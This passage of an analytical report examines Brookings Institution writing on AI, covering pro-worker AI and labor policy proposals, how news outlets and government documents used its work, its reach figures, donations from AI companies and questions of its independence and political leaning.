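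A graduate who can't find a first job could use the training and the internet access, but has no former employer to claim the credit. Holzer's layoff tax and wage insurance also depend on someone having lost a job. Irwin and Brown describe a proposal that fits a hiring slowdown better. Gene Sperling, who advised three presidents on economic policy, would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

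West takes the technology largely as given, while Acemoglu and colleagues want to change what companies build. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five kinds of technological change: making workers more productive, making equipment more productive, automating tasks, narrowing the gap between experts and novices, and creating new tasks. In their view, only new tasks are unambiguously good for workers, because they create demand for new expertise.

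Two of their three imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance illustrate the choice, and either could keep aircraft flying. One guides a person with no specialized training through every step, so the airline no longer needs certified mechanics and can pay less. The other makes a mechanic's training more valuable by analyzing the mechanic's photographs and data, recommending tests and generating practice cases.

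One objection to pro-worker AI is that AI good enough to advise an expert may soon be good enough to replace one. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that an automated system has to be almost flawless, whereas an adviser can be useful even if it makes mistakes, because the expert catches them. This is a reasonable answer for work where errors are serious, but it depends on AI remaining unreliable. As AI improves, employers have less reason to keep the expert, and the case for pro-worker AI has to depend more on new tasks for workers than on the need for experts to supervise AI.

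The three economists think markets will produce too little pro-worker AI, because leading firms expect higher returns from automation and much of the AI field's highest goal is to build machines that exceed all human abilities. They consider nine policy directions, including public investment in AI for health care and education, a tax code that favors automation less, and protection against the theft of workers' expertise. Another is looser occupational licensing, which West also wants. It could help displaced workers enter new occupations and let workers with good AI tools do tasks now reserved for other occupations, but current license holders would face more competition.

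Friedler, Booth and colleagues (2026) argue in *A people-first vision for the future of work* that work was getting worse before AI, with employees routinely underpaid and overworked, and that the arrival of AI is an opportunity to address this. By their standard, preserving every existing job would not be enough.

These approaches are compatible, and Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) combines them in a framework of "brakes", which slow automation; "steers", which influence employers' and workers' choices; "buffers", which strengthen the safety net; and "shifts", such as a shorter working week or wider ownership of the wealth AI creates. Its author says there is no consensus on how AI has affected jobs so far, but wants governments to prepare anyway. Just under 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and the author cites a 2024 Brookings finding that the jobs most exposed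 to AI are the least likely to be unionized. "Worker voice", another of the nine directions in the pro-worker AI paper, is therefore weakest in the office jobs AI could change most.

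## Who uses this work, and how independent is it?

Reporters, congressional researchers and federal agencies use AI work by Brookings authors, but there is no documented case of one of their articles changing a policy. Several large technology companies give Brookings money, and its authors have sharply criticized some of them. This is good evidence that donors can't veto articles, but weaker evidence that their money has no effect.

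### In the press

Reporters often just want a quote from a scholar. In December 2026, Brookings's CTI page listed recent appearances by the center's scholars. Darrell West discussed data centers and the midterms with NPR, and AI's place in the elections with the news site NOTUS. The New York Times talked to Nicol Turner Lee about the effects of data center demand on rural communities. CNBC quoted Cameron Kerry, who works on privacy and AI policy, about the technology leaders at the G7 meeting in France.

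The list doesn't connect these conversations to any particular article. NPR might have called West even if he had never written for a blog. The list also includes awards and an op-ed by Mark MacCarthy in Tech Policy Press, but the op-ed is more of his own writing and doesn't show that anyone else used his work.

Readers can compare a news story about a finding with the original report. The January 2026 report by Manning and colleagues, which combined workers' exposure to AI with their capacity to adapt, is a useful test because a news story could mistake exposure, which measures tasks, for job losses.

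Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* (2026) reported that millions of workers are highly exposed to AI "and so risk job loss". An exposure score can't support that inference on its own. Gizmodo's headline, *Workers Most at Risk of Being Hit by AI Layoffs*, went further, though the article discussed what would happen "if and when" AI took people's jobs. It also mentioned that the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas did not expect AI to displace many jobs over the next decade.

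The Washington Post turned the data into a searchable chart of occupations. In *See which jobs are most threatened by AI*, Schaul and Ovide (2026) were more cautious than their headline suggests. They described who would be most at risk "if AI transforms work" and warned that researchers have been "terrible at predicting" what new technologies do to workers.

The headlines therefore overstated the research more than the articles did. All three outlets included the main finding, that most highly exposed workers are well placed to find other jobs. The reporters had some excuse, since the report's own title refers to "AI-driven job displacement".

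Two of its four authors, including the lead author, work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a separate research organization. The Post named both institutions, but Route Fifty and Gizmodo described the work as Brookings research.

### In official documents

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 Congressional Research Service report for members of Congress, cites two Brookings articles. One, by Kevin Bryan and Florenta Teodoridis, is about balancing regulation with incentives to innovate. The other, by the former CTI fellow Chinasa Okolo, is about including poorer countries in AI governance, and it appears in a footnote beside a United Nations report. The citations show that congressional researchers found the articles useful as background, but not that any lawmaker agreed with them. The researchers set out options for Congress without choosing among them.

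The Brookings Institution's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists several more citations. In July 2024 the FCC proposed rules on disclosing AI-generated content in political ads, citing an article by West on how AI helps campaigns target particular voters. That December, a bipartisan House task force on AI cited Okolo and Marie Tano on the gig workers who label training data, and Alex Engler on how government agencies should report their use of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* also cites Okolo, but she contributed three of its sections, so this is weaker evidence that outsiders sought out her work.

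None of these articles is a confirmed Up Front post. Brookings sometimes credits a blog by name, as in its annual report, which says the media widely cited Elaine Kamarck's FixGov posts on how a party replaces its presidential nominee. But the pages on AI don't name any blog.

### Has any policy changed because of it?

Brookings also claims to have influenced policy directly. It says that recommendations Kerry and Joshua Meltzer sent the Trump administration for its AI Action Plan "were reflected in" White House memos on how agencies buy AI. But the government had its own reasons to write such memos. According to the Congressional Research Service, the April 2025 memo on buying AI replaced one that the White House budget office had issued because a law required it. It would take an official's account or a comparison of drafts to show that Kerry and Meltzer changed the new version.

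A more plausible claim of influence concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Brookings says the agreement drew heavily on a dialogue its foreign policy scholars had held with Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2019, and that Ryan Hass and his colleagues coordinated with American officials throughout. These contacts explain how the ideas could have reached the two governments. But this is Brookings' own account, and the influence would have come from private talks rather than published commentary.

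The Brookings Institution's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) credits Kerry with informing "key elements" of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which never became law. It also says that Mark Muro's 2019 research contributed to the approval of a $10 billion program for regional technology centers. Congress created that program, and Muro had proposed something similar three years earlier. But the program was meant to spread technology jobs across the country, so we can learn little from it about the influence of short articles on AI.

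### What the reach figures count

The table compares the figures Brookings published for its output and audience in its *Annual Report 2022* with those in the next year's report, which covers July 2022 to June 2023.

| Measure | 2022 report | 2023 report |
|---|---|---|
| Short pieces | 1,209 "blogs" | 1,363 "commentaries" |
| Research reports | 426 | 356 |
| Testimonies | 29 | 17 |
| Media mentions | 136,000 | 182,000 |
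| Website views | 55 million | 46 million |

The first row may not count quite the same thing in both years, because "blogs" became "commentaries". Media mentions rose by about a third while website views fell by about a sixth, so press attention is a poor guide even to website readership.

The 2025 report has no such page of figures. Brookings' president, Cecilia Rouse, writes in it that the institution uses analytics and AI to learn where its reach "is translating into impact", but she gives no results.

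These totals all cover the whole institution, so they don't isolate Up Front or AI. They count a quote about Ukraine the same as a story about an AI report, and a critical mention the same as a favorable one. Republication can also inflate them. When KFF Health News quoted the Brookings fellow Farah Khan on work requirements for Medicaid, nearly 150 outlets ran the same article, so one interview may have added nearly 150 mentions.

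The closest figure for AI comes from the 2023 report, which says that CTI scholars' efforts to explain AI led to more than 170 citations in leading news outlets. The citations show demand for these explanations in the months after ChatGPT's release, but not how readers or officials used them.

### Which AI companies give money?

Brookings lists its donors by donation range. Its 2023 annual report and *Honor Roll* (2026) give these ranges for four of the largest AI developers.

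| Donor | July 2022–June 2023 | July 2024–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $2 million or more | $100,000–$249,999 |
| Amazon | $500,000–$999,999 | $500,000–$999,999 |
| Google | $500,000–$999,999 | Not listed |
| Google.org, Google's charitable arm | $250,000–$499,999 | Not listed |
| Meta | $250,000–$499,999 | $250,000–$499,999 |

Google.org soon returned as a donor. The Brookings Institution's *Contributors List* (2026) shows that Google.org and Amazon each gave between $500,000 and $999,999 in the second half of 2025. In the year to June 2025, the chip designer Qualcomm gave at least $100,000, and Salesforce and the chipmaker TSMC each gave at least $50,000. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are not on the list for that year.

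The six technology companies named here for that year gave between $1.05 million and $2.2 million in total, roughly 1% to 2% of Brookings' revenue of about $106 million. Brookings could survive without that money. A single research center might find the loss much harder, but the lists don't show which program received which gift.

The standard notice under Brookings articles mentions "a diverse array of funders" without naming any. The same notice appears under Turner Lee's 2025 testimony, *Shaping the future of AI through responsible innovation*, and under *Improving college prep for low income students*, which has nothing to do with AI. Someone reading about Amazon would have to find the donor list separately, and still couldn't tell whether Amazon had paid for the work.

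Brookings has stricter rules for testimony. According to its *Congressional Testimony Disclosure*, scholars must tell Congress that their views are personal. Brookings updates its list of contributors twice a year to comply with House rules. It acknowledges that some contributions may be related to the subjects of hearings at which its scholars testify, but doesn't say which contributions or hearings.

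Corporations, their foundations and governments can't give to Brookings anonymously. Individuals can ask to, and Brookings decides case by case, so a technology executive could in principle make a large personal gift without the public knowing.

### Does the money shape the work?

Critics of think tanks argue that donors buy influence under the cover of independent research. The best-documented case at Brookings involves foreign governments. In 2014 The New York Times published documents showing that Brookings had accepted grants from Norway that came with specific policy requests, and had helped Norway gain access to American officials. It also reported that Qatar had given Brookings $14.8 million over four years. A former visiting fellow at Brookings' affiliate in Qatar said he learned at his job interview that he could not criticize the Qatari government in his papers.

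Brookings denied that funders' views affected its scholars' work. It pointed to publications that questioned Qatar's education reforms and criticized the country's support for militants in Syria. It later said that its agreements with Qatar specifically protected scholars' independence.

The Washington Post reported in 2018 that Brookings had also taken corporate money, from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, between 2012 and 2018. The payments gave Brookings a conflict of interest when its scholars wrote about Chinese technology. There is less evidence of any effect in this case, and the payments don't prove that anyone wrote differently.

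In June 2022 Brookings' president, John Allen, resigned during a federal investigation into lobbying for Qatar. The investigation ended without charges. In the 2022 annual report, the interim president, Amy Liu, wrote that Brookings was introducing new standards for reviewing research and updating the policies that protect its independence.

Such policies work best against a donor who tries to block or change an article. They do less to limit donors' influence on the choice of subjects. A scholar may be free to reach any conclusion, but a center still has to pay for the research, which is easier when a company or foundation is interested in the question. Companies aren't the only donors with an interest in AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that takes the risk of an AI catastrophe very seriously, gave Brookings between $100,000 and $249,999 in the year to June 2023.

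Direct control by AI companies is hard to believe, because donors with a veto would presumably have used it against some of what Brookings has published. Tom Wheeler attacked the September 2026 accord on a Brookings blog although the heads of Google and Meta had signed it, and his articles with Bill Baer call for much tougher oversight of the industry.

However, calling for regulation doesn't by itself prove independence from the industry. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts suspect technology companies of seeking rules that would protect their own position. Sam Altman's licensing proposal drew that objection. Wheeler rejected licensing partly for the same reason, which is better evidence of his independence than a general call for rules would be.

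A stronger test could use the donor lists. Microsoft's giving fell from at least $2 million a year to less than $250,000 within two years. If money affected the commentary, articles about Microsoft might have become more critical afterwards, compared with articles about Amazon, whose giving stayed in the same range. A researcher would have to allow for changes in what the two companies did.

### Left, right or center?

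News outlets don't agree on where Brookings stands politically. The Washington Post has variously called it centrist, liberal and center-left, while the Financial Times has called it center-right. Fairness and Accuracy in Reporting, a progressive media watchdog, has called it conservative. These labels depend partly on where the people using them think the center is.

Groseclose and Milyo (2005), in *A Measure of Media Bias*, looked instead at which members of Congress cited Brookings between 1993 and 2002. Conservatives cited it almost as often as liberals, which gave it a score of 53 on a scale where 100 is the most liberal. This is better evidence than a newspaper's label, but is more than twenty years old and covers every subject Brookings works on.

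There is less evidence on AI, and some of it points toward the Democrats. Wheeler and Baer both served in the Obama administration. The House lists Turner Lee as the "Minority Witness" at a hearing during the current Congress, meaning the Democrats invited her. But Kerry and Meltzer offered their recommendations to a Republican administration, and the House task force that cited Okolo, Tano and Engler had members from both parties.
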